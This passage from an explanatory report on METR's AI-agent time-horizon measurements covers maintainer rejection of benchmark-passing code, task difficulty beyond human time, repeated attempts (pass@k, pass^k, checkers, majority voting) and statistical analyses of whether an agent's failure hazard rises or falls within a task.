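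METR staff then read 15 of the submissions as a project maintainer would and judged none of them ready to merge. Each had at least three of five kinds of defect, which included missing tests, poor documentation and badly formatted code. Even the four submissions that had passed the tests would have needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average. With only 15 submissions, the true acceptance rate could be as high as about 20 percent. The two projects also have unusually strict standards.

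METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with actual maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming issues with automatic tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes that five models had proposed for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written changes, so METR treated 68 percent as the equivalent of a perfect score.

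After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a submission after review, so METR does not conclude that the models can't meet the standard.

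The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, was about 50 minutes under automatic scoring and about 8 minutes under the maintainers' judgement. Both estimates are unstable because the benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, and finding the 50 percent point requires extrapolation.

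The acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the automatic pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). This would conflict with Kwa and colleagues' finding of equal progress on messy and clean tasks. But the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that led the field when they came out. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise weak. There is much stronger evidence that the acceptance rate is lower than the pass rate.

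### From human time to difficulty

Tasks of equal length differ in ways other than messiness. Kwa and colleagues found that the correlation between models' success rates across tasks averaged about 0.7, and was still 0.38 after they accounted for task length. Models therefore tend to do better or worse than length predicts on the same tasks, which suggests that the time a task takes humans captures only part of its difficulty.

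Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty in their October 2026 preprint. They give each agent j an ability a_j and each task i a difficulty θ_i, which nobody observes directly, and assume that

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a_j − b · θ_i

where p is the agent's chance of success and b is the same for all agents. A task that most agents fail gets a high θ, whatever its length. They then model the difficulty as

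θ_i = f(log₂ t_i) + family effect + task effect

The function f converts human time into the average difficulty of tasks of that length. The other two terms allow a whole family of tasks, or a single task, to be harder or easier than its length suggests.

METR fits a logistic curve, which is equivalent to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, and require only that it never falls. METR had tried splines without improving its predictions, but it fitted a separate one to each agent. Nguyen and Fithian fit one shape to all 26 agents at once, so they have far more data for estimating each bend.

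The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that the bend wasn't just noise, the fit was tested on held-out task families, and its estimates were better than the shared-slope logistic's on all 12 measures of accuracy. A simpler version that only replaces the straight line with a spline was also more accurate on all 12, so the improvement doesn't depend on the more elaborate model of difficulty. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual agents, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

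The spline's flat stretch means that the nearly four doublings of task length between 2 and 30 minutes add hardly any difficulty, contrary to the logistic curve's assumption that each doubling adds the same amount. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent's horizon could rise from 4 to 15 minutes while its success rates at every length barely changed.

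Noise in the human times may partly explain the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varies a lot from task to task, human time in this range will be a poor measure of the work itself. Nguyen and Fithian don't test this explanation.

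The exponential growth in METR's chart still appears in their reanalysis, which doesn't use release dates in the fit. When they plotted the agents' estimated abilities on a suitably stretched scale, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996), and closer to it than their own corrected horizons were. They suggest that METR's method may be measuring general ability on the suite and labeling it in minutes. The labels are least trustworthy in the flat stretch, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on tasks longer than those in the current suite.

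### The typical task and the random task

Differences in difficulty also make the phrase "80 percent horizon" ambiguous, as Jonas Moss pointed out in February 2026 in an unreviewed reanalysis of METR's data. Moss distinguishes two meanings. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding on a task of that length picked at random. Someone giving an agent an unfamiliar job needs the marginal horizon.

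The two agree at 50 percent but differ at 80 percent. Suppose that at every length, a third of the tasks are typical, a third are as hard as typical tasks four times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks a quarter as long. Suppose also that the agent's curve on typical tasks is logistic, with a T50 of one hour and a slope of 2. The last column gives the ordinary logistic curve of the example agent from earlier sections, which has the same T50 and a slope of 1.

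| Human time | Easy task | Typical task | Hard task | Random task (average) | Logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 81% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 98% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 50% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 20% | 1.5% | 34% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 19% | 20% |

At one hour, the agent's success rate is 50 percent on typical tasks, 44 points higher on easy ones and 44 points lower on hard ones, so the average is also 50 percent. At 30 minutes, its success rate on typical tasks is 80 percent. The rate on easy tasks can be at most 20 points higher than that, while the rate on hard ones is 60 points lower, so the average is only 66 percent. The agent completes 80 percent of a random selection of tasks when they are about 16 minutes long. Its typical T80 is therefore 30 minutes, and its marginal T80 is about 16 minutes.

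A wider spread in difficulty increases the gap. If the hard tasks were like typical tasks 16 times as long, and the easy tasks like typical tasks a sixteenth as long, the marginal T80 would be under five minutes. Moss estimates a spread of about this size. In his model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as one about 22 times as long.

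His two 80 percent horizons therefore differ by roughly a factor of ten or more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he puts the typical horizon at 21 minutes and the marginal horizon at 0.8 minutes, while METR's published figure is 15 minutes. He initially described METR's method as roughly measuring the typical horizon, which would make its 80 percent horizons far too long for practical use.

METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the method comes closer to measuring the marginal horizon. The logistic fit includes every run on tasks of about a given length, whatever their difficulty, and METR never calculates a typical difficulty. Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling choices, agreed and explained that variation in difficulty makes the fitted slope flatter. In the table, for example, the agent's slope on typical tasks is 2, but a logistic with a slope of 1 and no difficulty term matches its average success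 to within about one percentage point up to four hours. At eight hours the two differ, at 7 and 11 percent. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to call METR's figure typical, but he doubted that it corresponds exactly to the marginal horizon either.

Moss's marginal horizons are much shorter than METR's. Kwa, taking the newest model in the analysis to be Claude Opus 4.5, compared its marginal T80 of 5 minutes with METR's 42. Barry had built a similar model, but his marginal horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's values. He thought the results might differ because some tasks' human times are experts' estimates. If an estimate is badly wrong, the task looks unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's model treats the error as a difference in difficulty. Barry measured the spread in difficulty only on tasks that people had completed. Moss found this explanation plausible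 and expected that allowing for errors in the human times would narrow the gap.

METR's T80 therefore doesn't need a tenfold correction just because tasks of equal length differ. But one careful model puts T80 at about an eighth of METR's value and another at about twice METR's value, so the data leave its true value very uncertain.

### What the correlation can say about cause

Evidence from existing tasks shows that an agent's chance of success depends on more than how long the task takes a human. At equal length, messier tasks have lower success rates, and tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one model tend to be unexpectedly hard for others. Stricter grading also lowers the success rate, even though the task's length stays the same. Human time remains a good predictor of success on METR's suite, but this doesn't show that longer tasks fail more often because of their length.

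One issue in METR's own code repository asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed 93 minutes, and three models failed in all of about 30 runs. On a success curve, the failures are puzzling if the maintainer's time is used as the task's length, but unsurprising if the contractor's is. Kwa and colleagues found that, in general, contractors' times predicted the models' results on the repository's issues better than maintainers' times did.

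Contractors often had trouble because they didn't know the tools or techniques the code used, while the models knew these but struggled with the larger context of a working codebase. So the time a contractor spends looking up an unfamiliar tool can help predict an agent's failure even though the agent already knows the tool.

The prediction can also fail when the factors that usually accompany length are different. In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of freelance programming jobs with their real prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and success rate. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

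Existing tasks also can't show how much of the decline comes from more steps, harder steps or messiness, because all three tend to increase together as tasks get longer. Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can even make the hazard rate appear to fall as an agent works when it doesn't. Adding messiness scores to the regression helps only with the labeled properties, and only if the suite contains enough short, messy tasks and long, clean ones. METR's suite has very few short, messy tasks.

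The effect of length also depends on how a task is lengthened. Someone can double the time a task takes a human by adding more of the same steps, replacing an easy step with a hard one or scrambling the file names, and an agent may respond differently to each change. In METR's file-name experiment, o1 may even have improved. To measure the effect of extra steps, researchers need to add steps without changing the difficulty of each step or the surrounding conditions.

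## Several attempts at the same task

A success curve gives the chance that a single run succeeds. Someone who runs an agent several times on the same task may do much better than that, or no better, depending on how often the runs fail together.

Two quantities describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has probability p of completing a particular task in each run, and the runs are independent, then

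pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each run independently has an 80 percent chance of success, four runs will include at least one success 99.8 percent of the time, but all four will succeed only 41 percent of the time.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Researchers have to estimate p from the y of n runs that succeeded, and putting y/n into these formulas gives a biased answer. Suppose p is 50 percent, so the true pass^2 is 25 percent. With two runs, the estimate is 100 percent if both succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, 25 percent if one succeeds, which happens half the time, and 0 if neither does. The average estimate is 37.5 percent, which is too high.

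An unbiased method looks at every possible group of k runs among the n and counts the groups in which all the runs succeeded. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, the estimates are

pass^k: C(y, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − y, k) / C(n, k)

If independent runs of a task each succeed with probability p, a group of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes. The pass^k formula estimates this probability by calculating the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain only successes, which on average equals p^k. For a task with six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 70 groups of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 21 percent. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32 percent. The pass@k formula makes the same count for groups that contain only failures. Zhao applies the pass^k formula to METR's data.

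Pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds on all four attempts at a task, has to be calculated for each task before averaging over tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 50 percent and a pass^4 of 50 percent, whereas raising the average success rate to the fourth power would give only 6 percent.

Neither formula works if k is larger than n, so METR's six to eight runs per task aren't enough to estimate pass@10 without assuming how success probabilities vary between tasks. Eight failures in a row don't show that a task is impossible for the agent. An agent with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts.

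### Who needs which measure

Pass@k matters to someone who can check the results. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run an agent ten times and keep any version that passes.

Someone who can't check an agent's work has to accept whatever it produces. For a job that comes up once, the relevant figure is the single-run success rate. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, matters when the same job recurs and every result counts, as when a shop's agent handles refund requests. Even at a 98 percent success rate per run, the minimum that METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives for some work, 50 independent runs would all succeed only 36 percent of the time.

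### Ten attempts at equally hard tasks

Extra attempts help most if all tasks of a given length have the same success probability and the runs are independent. The best of ten runs then succeeds half the time when

(1 − p)^10 = 0.5

which gives p = 6.7 percent. The new T50 is therefore the task length at which a single run succeeds 6.7 percent of the time, and this length depends heavily on the tail of the success curve.

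The success rate falls to 6.7 percent at 13.9 times T50 under a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, but at only 3.9 times T50 under Ord's constant-hazard model. Ten attempts would therefore raise the example agent's horizon from one hour to almost 14 hours under the log-logistic curve, or to just under four hours under the constant-hazard model.

More attempts widen the difference. A hundred would multiply T50 by 144 under the log-logistic curve and by 7.2 under constant hazard. The horizon grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts under the log-logistic curve, while under constant hazard each doubling of attempts adds only about one T50. A flatter logistic curve would increase the gain from repetition further. With a slope of 0.6, ten attempts would multiply T50 by 81.

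The curves differ less on pass^k, which depends on success rates on short tasks. For all ten runs to succeed half the time, a single run must succeed 93.3 percent of the time. The example agent reaches that rate on 4.3-minute tasks under the log-logistic curve and on six-minute tasks under constant hazard.

### When extra attempts add nothing

At the opposite extreme, the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. It might fail a task because it lacks a required skill or misreads the instructions the same way every time. Every attempt at a task then has the same result, so pass@k and pass^k both equal the single-run success rate for every k, and T50 doesn't change.

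Agents with the same single-run success curve can benefit very differently from repeated attempts. An agent that solves 20 percent of four-hour tasks might have a one-in-five chance on each task, or it might always solve the same fifth of them and always fail the rest. If a task counts as solved when at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds, the success rate would rise to 89 percent in the first case and stay at 20 percent in the second.

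The factor of 13.9 also relies on assumptions that are hard to justify together. A log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 can arise because tasks of equal length have different constant hazards. If it does, ten attempts multiply T50 by only 4.0, because much of the curve's heavy tail consists of tasks that the agent would probably have solved on the first attempt.

### How often real runs agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 percent of the sets of runs by METR's agents, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The predicted share was 60 percent, so these agents are far from the equal-difficulty case.

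The predicted figure is high because it includes many tasks that are very easy or very hard for the agent. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at a task, eight independent runs will all succeed 92 percent of the time. The difference is much larger for tasks near an agent's horizon. On about two-thirds of METR's tasks in that range, GPT-5's runs either all succeeded or all failed. This would have happened on fewer than 5 percent of those tasks if tasks of the same length had been equally hard and the runs had been independent.

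Runs could also agree because a technical fault affected several of them at once. Zhao checked for this by comparing pairs of runs launched in the same batch with pairs from different batches. The same-batch pairs showed no clear tendency to agree more often, although the test would often miss a modest difference.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, cites results from τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single run, but only 25 percent in all eight runs. The eight-run figure would be 2 percent if all tasks were equally hard and the runs were independent, and 61 percent if every run of a task had the same outcome.

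*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a preprint from Princeton University, compares 14 models on two benchmarks. According to the project's results page, every model had a substantial gap between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k attempts succeed), so agreement between runs was far from perfect. Reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy improved substantially, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a summary by the same group. The group did not sort the tasks by length, so these results don't show whether runs agree more or less on long tasks.

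In a preprint, Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models three times on each of 396 tasks, which they sorted by length. Half of the tasks take people more than about 30 minutes. For the four strongest models, the variance in success rates across the longer tasks was 2.4 to 2.6 times the variance across the shorter ones. The researchers attribute this to capable models sometimes succeeding and sometimes failing on long tasks.

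But the variance would rise almost as much even if every run of a given task had the same result. The variance would then be S(1 − S), where S is the average success rate. The success rate of one of the four models, MiniMax M2.5, fell from 93.9 percent on the shorter tasks to 83.2 percent on the longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by 2.4, close to the 2.6 that Khanal and colleagues measured. The increase is therefore weak evidence that repeated runs become less consistent as tasks get longer.

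### The horizon for four successes

In *The reliability gap*, an unreviewed preprint of October 2026, Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría measured how much the time horizon shortens when four runs must all succeed. As Zhao reports, he fitted pass^4 curves to METR's run data and found the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time. Taking the geometric mean across models, the single-run horizon was 2.33 times as long as this four-run horizon in the first release of METR's data and 2.39 times as long in the second. At these ratios, an agent with a one-hour T50 would have a four-run horizon of about 25 minutes.

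If tasks of equal length were equally hard, the four-run horizon would be 5.3 times shorter than T50 under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and four times shorter under constant hazard. With perfect agreement, it would be the same as T50. The measured ratio lies between these extremes. (Zhao also uses the agreement between runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task, which requires further assumptions.)

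The measured ratio also gives a rough idea of what ten attempts might achieve. Suppose that the success probabilities of tasks at each length follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for probabilities that Nguyen and Fithian also use for repeated runs. Suppose too that the correlation between two runs of the same task is 0.5, where 0 means equal difficulty and 1 means perfect agreement. The pass@k curve is then

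pass@k = 1 − (1 − S)(1 − S/2)(1 − S/3) … (1 − S/k)

where S is the single-run success rate at that length. With a logistic slope of 1, this model gives a four-run horizon 2.37 times shorter than T50, almost exactly the measured average. The table shows what it implies for the example agent.

| Human time | One run | Best of 10, equal difficulty | Best of 10, correlation 0.5 | Best of 10, perfect agreement |
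|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 99.9% | 82% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 89% | 46% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 69% | 29% | 11% |
| 16 hours | 5.9% | 45% | 16% | 5.9% |
| 40 hours | 2.4% | 22% | 7% | 2.4% |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts raise the agent's horizon from one hour to about 3.5 hours, far short of 13.9 hours. GPT-5's runs agreed often enough near its horizon to imply a correlation of about 0.7. With that correlation, ten attempts would only about double the agent's horizon.

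These estimates assume that the correlation is the same at every task length, and they extrapolate to ten runs from data on at most eight. A few tasks with success probabilities of 1 or 2 percent would hardly change the four-run horizon, but they could noticeably increase the benefit of a hundred attempts.

Agreement between runs helps a user who can't check every result but can test the agent first. In the model with a correlation of 0.5, an agent that has completed a one-hour task in all four test runs has a 90 percent chance of completing it again. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard, the four successes would be luck and its chance would still be 50 percent.

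### Choosing among the attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one. Using the best of ten runs therefore requires a way to recognise it, and the figures above hold only if that check is perfect.

Suppose instead that the checker accepts every correct result but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. The user runs the agent until the checker accepts something, up to a limit of k attempts. If each attempt has the same success probability p, the chance of ending up with a correct result is

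p/A · (1 − (1 − A)^k), where A = p + (1 − p)f

A is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. However many attempts the user allows, the chance of a correct result can't exceed p/A. Unlimited attempts multiply the single-run odds of success by at most 1/f. With f = 0.1 and a logistic slope of 1, T50 can grow by at most a factor of ten, whereas with a perfect checker its growth has no upper limit.

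Majority voting needs no checker when the answers are easy to compare, such as a number found in a set of files. If every wrong run gives the same wrong answer, the majority is right only when more than half the runs are right. Voting then improves success on tasks shorter than T50 and reduces it on longer ones, making the curve steeper without moving T50. The table compares the methods for the example agent, again with tasks of equal difficulty. The vote uses 11 runs to avoid ties.

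| Human time | One run | Perfect checker, 10 attempts | Checker with f = 0.1, 10 attempts | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | over 99.9% | 98% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 98% | 83% | 12% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 89% | 69% | 1.2% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 69% | 50% | 0.05% |

The imperfect checker raises T50 to about eight hours instead of 14. Voting leaves T50 at one hour but raises T80 from 15 minutes to about 36. Voting would do better if the wrong answers differed from one another, since a correct answer given by three runs out of ten can still be the most common. But if a misleading phrase in the instructions leads most runs to the same wrong answer, voting will select that answer. Voting also doesn't work directly for a program or a report, because two correct versions are unlikely to match.

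An unreliable checker is more dangerous when tasks differ in difficulty. On a task the agent can't do, a checker with f = 0.1 wrongly accepts a single attempt 10 percent of the time, but it accepts at least one of ten attempts 65 percent of the time. The extra attempts make the user more likely to receive a wrong result they believe is right, instead of seeing that the agent failed.

This happens because the checker can make a new mistake on each attempt. A set of tests is more likely to miss the same errors every time, for example because none of the tests covers a certain requirement. If a checker accepted every wrong result on one task in ten and none on the others, the example agent's success rate on eight-hour tasks after ten attempts would be 63 percent instead of 50. On that one task in ten, however, the user would always accept the first attempt, so allowing more attempts would never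 correct a mistake.

Automatic tests can miss many problems in software. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. If every passing attempt had the same 50 percent chance of rejection, a user who chose among attempts with those tests alone could never raise the acceptance rate above 50 percent. A horizon based on the best of ten runs would then mostly reflect how often an agent can pass the tests, rather than its ability to write code that a maintainer would accept.

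## Whether the risk of failure falls within a single task

Hamilton's Weibull fits give a shape parameter κ below 1 for every model he analysed, and Ord took this to mean that an agent's hazard declines during a task. But κ is estimated by comparing different tasks, and it can also fall below 1 if some tasks are riskier than others throughout.

### Mixtures that imitate a falling hazard

Suppose that half the tasks at every length are hard and half are easy. Suppose also that the agent's hazard is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and four hours on easy ones.

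| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks | Hard tasks' share of successes | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.30% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 92% | 71% | 35% | 1.00% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 23% | 0.75% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 8% | 0.45% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.8% | 0.30% |

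The pooled hazard is an average of the two groups' hazards, 2.3 and 0.29 percent per minute, weighted by each group's share of the successes. Hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes as length increases, so the average falls toward the easy tasks' hazard. A Weibull curve through the pooled T50 and T80 (72 and 18.5 minutes) has κ = 0.83. That is within the range Hamilton found for leading models, even though the agent's risk of failure per minute here does not fall as it works through a task.

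Ord acknowledged this effect in his 2025 footnote and added that every task could have a constant hazard even if the aggregate did not show it. He does not return to the point in his 2026 post.

Engineers and demographers have known about the effect for decades. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (2000, first published in 1963), Proschan analysed air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airplanes. The pooled failure rate seemed to decrease over time, but each individual airplane had a constant rate.

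In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) note that the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release, which looks like gradual reform. The same decline would appear if some prisoners had reformed before release, the others never would, and the risk within each group stayed constant. In their numerical version, 80 percent of the population has a hazard of 0.06 and the rest 0.01, so the pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls toward 0.01.

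Mixing can also hide a rising hazard. Vaupel and Yashin combine defective machines that break early with others whose risk of failure rises steadily as they wear out. Someone who watched the whole batch only briefly would see the failure rate fall, although no machine was becoming safer. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, concluded that methods that ignore such differences underestimate how fast individual people age.

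### What a single curve can rule out

Zhao's preprint of November 2026 works out the effect for the curves that researchers have fitted to METR's data. When the logistic slope β is 1, a short calculation is enough. Give each task a constant hazard λ, and let λ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/T50. The average success rate at length t is then

∫ e^(−λt) · T50 · e^(−λ·T50) dλ = 1/(1 + t/T50)

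with the integral running over all positive λ. This is exactly the logistic curve with β = 1. For the example agent, with a T50 of one hour, the half-life would be longer than an hour on half of the tasks. It would be under 18 minutes on the hardest tenth and over six and a half hours on the easiest tenth.

Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce every logistic curve with slope β up to 1 and every Weibull curve with κ up to 1. The proof uses Bernstein's theorem that a curve is a mixture of falling exponentials exactly when its successive derivatives alternate in sign. If β is above 1, the logistic hazard rises at first, whereas the hazard of such a mixture never rises.

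The constant-hazard and logistic models could therefore both be right, with one describing each task and the other the whole suite. Pranay Mahendrakar makes a similar argument in *Three hazards under one horizon*, an unreviewed preprint of October 2026. As Zhao reports it, the constant-hazard, step-level and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. An agent might make errors and recover from them irregularly from step to step, have a steady overall risk of failure on each task, and still produce a logistic curve across a suite of unequal tasks. Mahendrakar adds that the trend in T50 barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast of high reliability does. To separate the levels, Mahendrakar wants researchers to publish how success rates from repeated attempts are distributed over tasks.

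Zhao then lets the hazard rise or fall within each task. Task i has its own difficulty Z, which statisticians call its frailty, and the agent's chance of success on it is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^κ_w)

where s is a fixed time scale and κ_w is the within-task shape. A κ_w below 1 means a hazard that falls as the agent works through a task, and a κ_w above 1 means one that rises. Zhao proves that this model can produce a logistic curve of slope β if and only if κ_w is at least β, and a Weibull curve of shape κ if and only if κ_w is at least κ.

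β is only a lower bound on κ_w because averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can flatten a curve but can't steepen it. If κ_w were smaller than β, the average difficulty would have to be zero, and the agent would never fail.

A logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 is thus compatible with a κ_w of 0.8, 1 or 2, meaning a falling, constant or rising hazard respectively. All three give the same success rate at every task length, so adding more tasks to the suite would not distinguish them. Likewise, a fitted κ of 0.6 excludes only values of κ_w below 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, κ was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord.

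### Two runs of the same task

Repeated runs contain information that the success curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent, the probability that both succeed is p², or exp(−2Z · (t/s)^κ_w). Making a task 2^(1/κ_w) times as long also doubles the exponent. This holds whatever the value of Z, so it holds for the average over tasks too:

probability that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/κ_w) · t)

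If task length is plotted in doublings, the curve for succeeding at the same task twice is the single-run curve shifted toward shorter tasks by 1/κ_w doublings. With a constant hazard, completing a one-hour task twice is as likely as completing a two-hour task once, so the shift is one doubling. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is less risky than the first, so the equivalent single task is longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is shorter than two hours.

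For an agent with a T50 of one hour and a slope of 0.8, the numbers are:

| κ_w | Hazard within a task | Shift in doublings | Single task as hard as two one-hour runs | Both one-hour runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 1.25 | 2 h 23 min | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 1 | 2 h | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 0.5 | 1 h 25 min | 43% |

To estimate κ_w, a researcher reads the table from right to left. If the agent completes half of its one-hour runs and both runs succeed in 43 percent of pairs, the researcher finds the task length at which the single-run curve falls to 43 percent. That length is 85 minutes, half a doubling beyond 60, so κ_w is 2.

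Closer agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Runs agree when tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, and such differences flatten the average success curve. The agent's success on any one task must therefore fall more steeply with length than the observed average does, which means a higher κ_w.

According to METR's figures, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. For a rough calculation, suppose it solved the remaining tasks in one to seven of eight runs, with each number of successes equally common. A single run then succeeds 50 percent of the time, and two runs on the same task both succeed 43 percent of the time. With GPT-5's slope of 0.84, the success rate falls from 50 to 43 percent when tasks become about 1.4 times as long. This is again about half a doubling, so κ_w would be about 2.

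The method needs a lot of data because the rate of double success differs by only three percentage points between the falling and constant hazards in the table.

### Zhao's results for METR's runs

Zhao's preprint has not been peer reviewed. Zhao states in it that AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao reports personally checking the proofs and results. A reader can verify the shift formula in a few lines, but the estimates from METR's data depend on a lot of code and many analytical choices, so they deserve more caution until someone else reproduces them.

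To estimate 1/κ_w, Zhao fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rates, then fits a second logistic curve with the same slope to the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. The horizontal distance between the curves is the estimate, and a bootstrap over task families gives the margins of error. Zhao calls agents with a T50 of at least 100 minutes frontier models, of which there are five in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1.

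A shift of more than one doubling would indicate a falling hazard. No model's 95 percent interval lies entirely above one doubling, in either release or in any of the several hundred combinations of model and method that Zhao counts as evidence. Zhao stresses that this does not rule out a falling hazard. Many of the intervals include values both above and below one.

Some intervals lie entirely below one, which suggests a rising hazard. The table gives results for frontier models when Zhao pairs only runs from different batches, so that a technical fault in one batch can't make paired runs agree.

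| Agent | Data | Shift in doublings (1/κ_w) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | TH1.0 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | TH1.0 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1.0 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |
| Claude 4 Opus | TH1.1 | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.19 |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.82 |
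| GPT-5.3-Codex | TH1.1 | 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.05 |

All five intervals in TH1.0 are below one, as are three of the five in TH1.1. The other five frontier models in TH1.1 had too few tasks with runs in more than one batch to calculate an interval. The eight results are not independent, because the agents attempted the same tasks and the two releases share 155 tasks. Zhao also did not correct for the number of intervals, some of which could be below one by chance.

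For o3 and GPT-5, part of the result comes from the ordinary success curve. Zhao's fits give them slopes of 1.07 and 1.11 in TH1.0, and a slope above 1 is enough to imply a rising hazard in this model. In TH1.1 their slopes are about 0.90 and 0.79, so that evidence depends on the task suite.

The pattern weakens when Zhao uses only tasks that people completed, excluding those with estimated times. In TH1.1, none of the ten frontier models then has an interval below one, even with all pairs of runs included. In TH1.0, three of the five still do. Removing tasks widens the intervals, which could explain some of the change, but the estimates also move. Across all eligible TH1.1 models, the median shift is 0.66 on the full suite, 0.78 on tasks timed by people and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times.

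The median for the full suite is lower than the median for either part, so combining two kinds of task in one curve may create some of the apparent rise. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks with estimated times. Zhao suggests errors in the human times and the mix of tasks as possible explanations, but has not been able to confirm either.

### How much the assumptions matter

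The method treats agreement between runs as evidence about the task. If runs agree for some other reason, the estimated shift is too small and the hazard appears to rise. Explaining away a frontier model's result from all pairs of runs would require a leftover correlation between runs of 0.26 to 0.65 in TH1.1 and 0.57 to 0.77 in TH1.0. These values are large, but the data for the TH1.0 frontier models are too sparse to exclude them, so Zhao relies on pairs of runs from different batches for those models. This does not remove correlation from a cause that persists across batches.

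METR also restarts many runs when its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. This doesn't affect the shift if restarts are unrelated to how hard a task is for the agent, but the shift changes if hard, long tasks are more likely to have enough usable runs to enter the analysis. In two artificial examples with a constant hazard, Zhao gets shifts of 1.14 and 1.73 instead of 1. Both errors make the hazard appear to fall, though Zhao's theory doesn't guarantee that direction in general.

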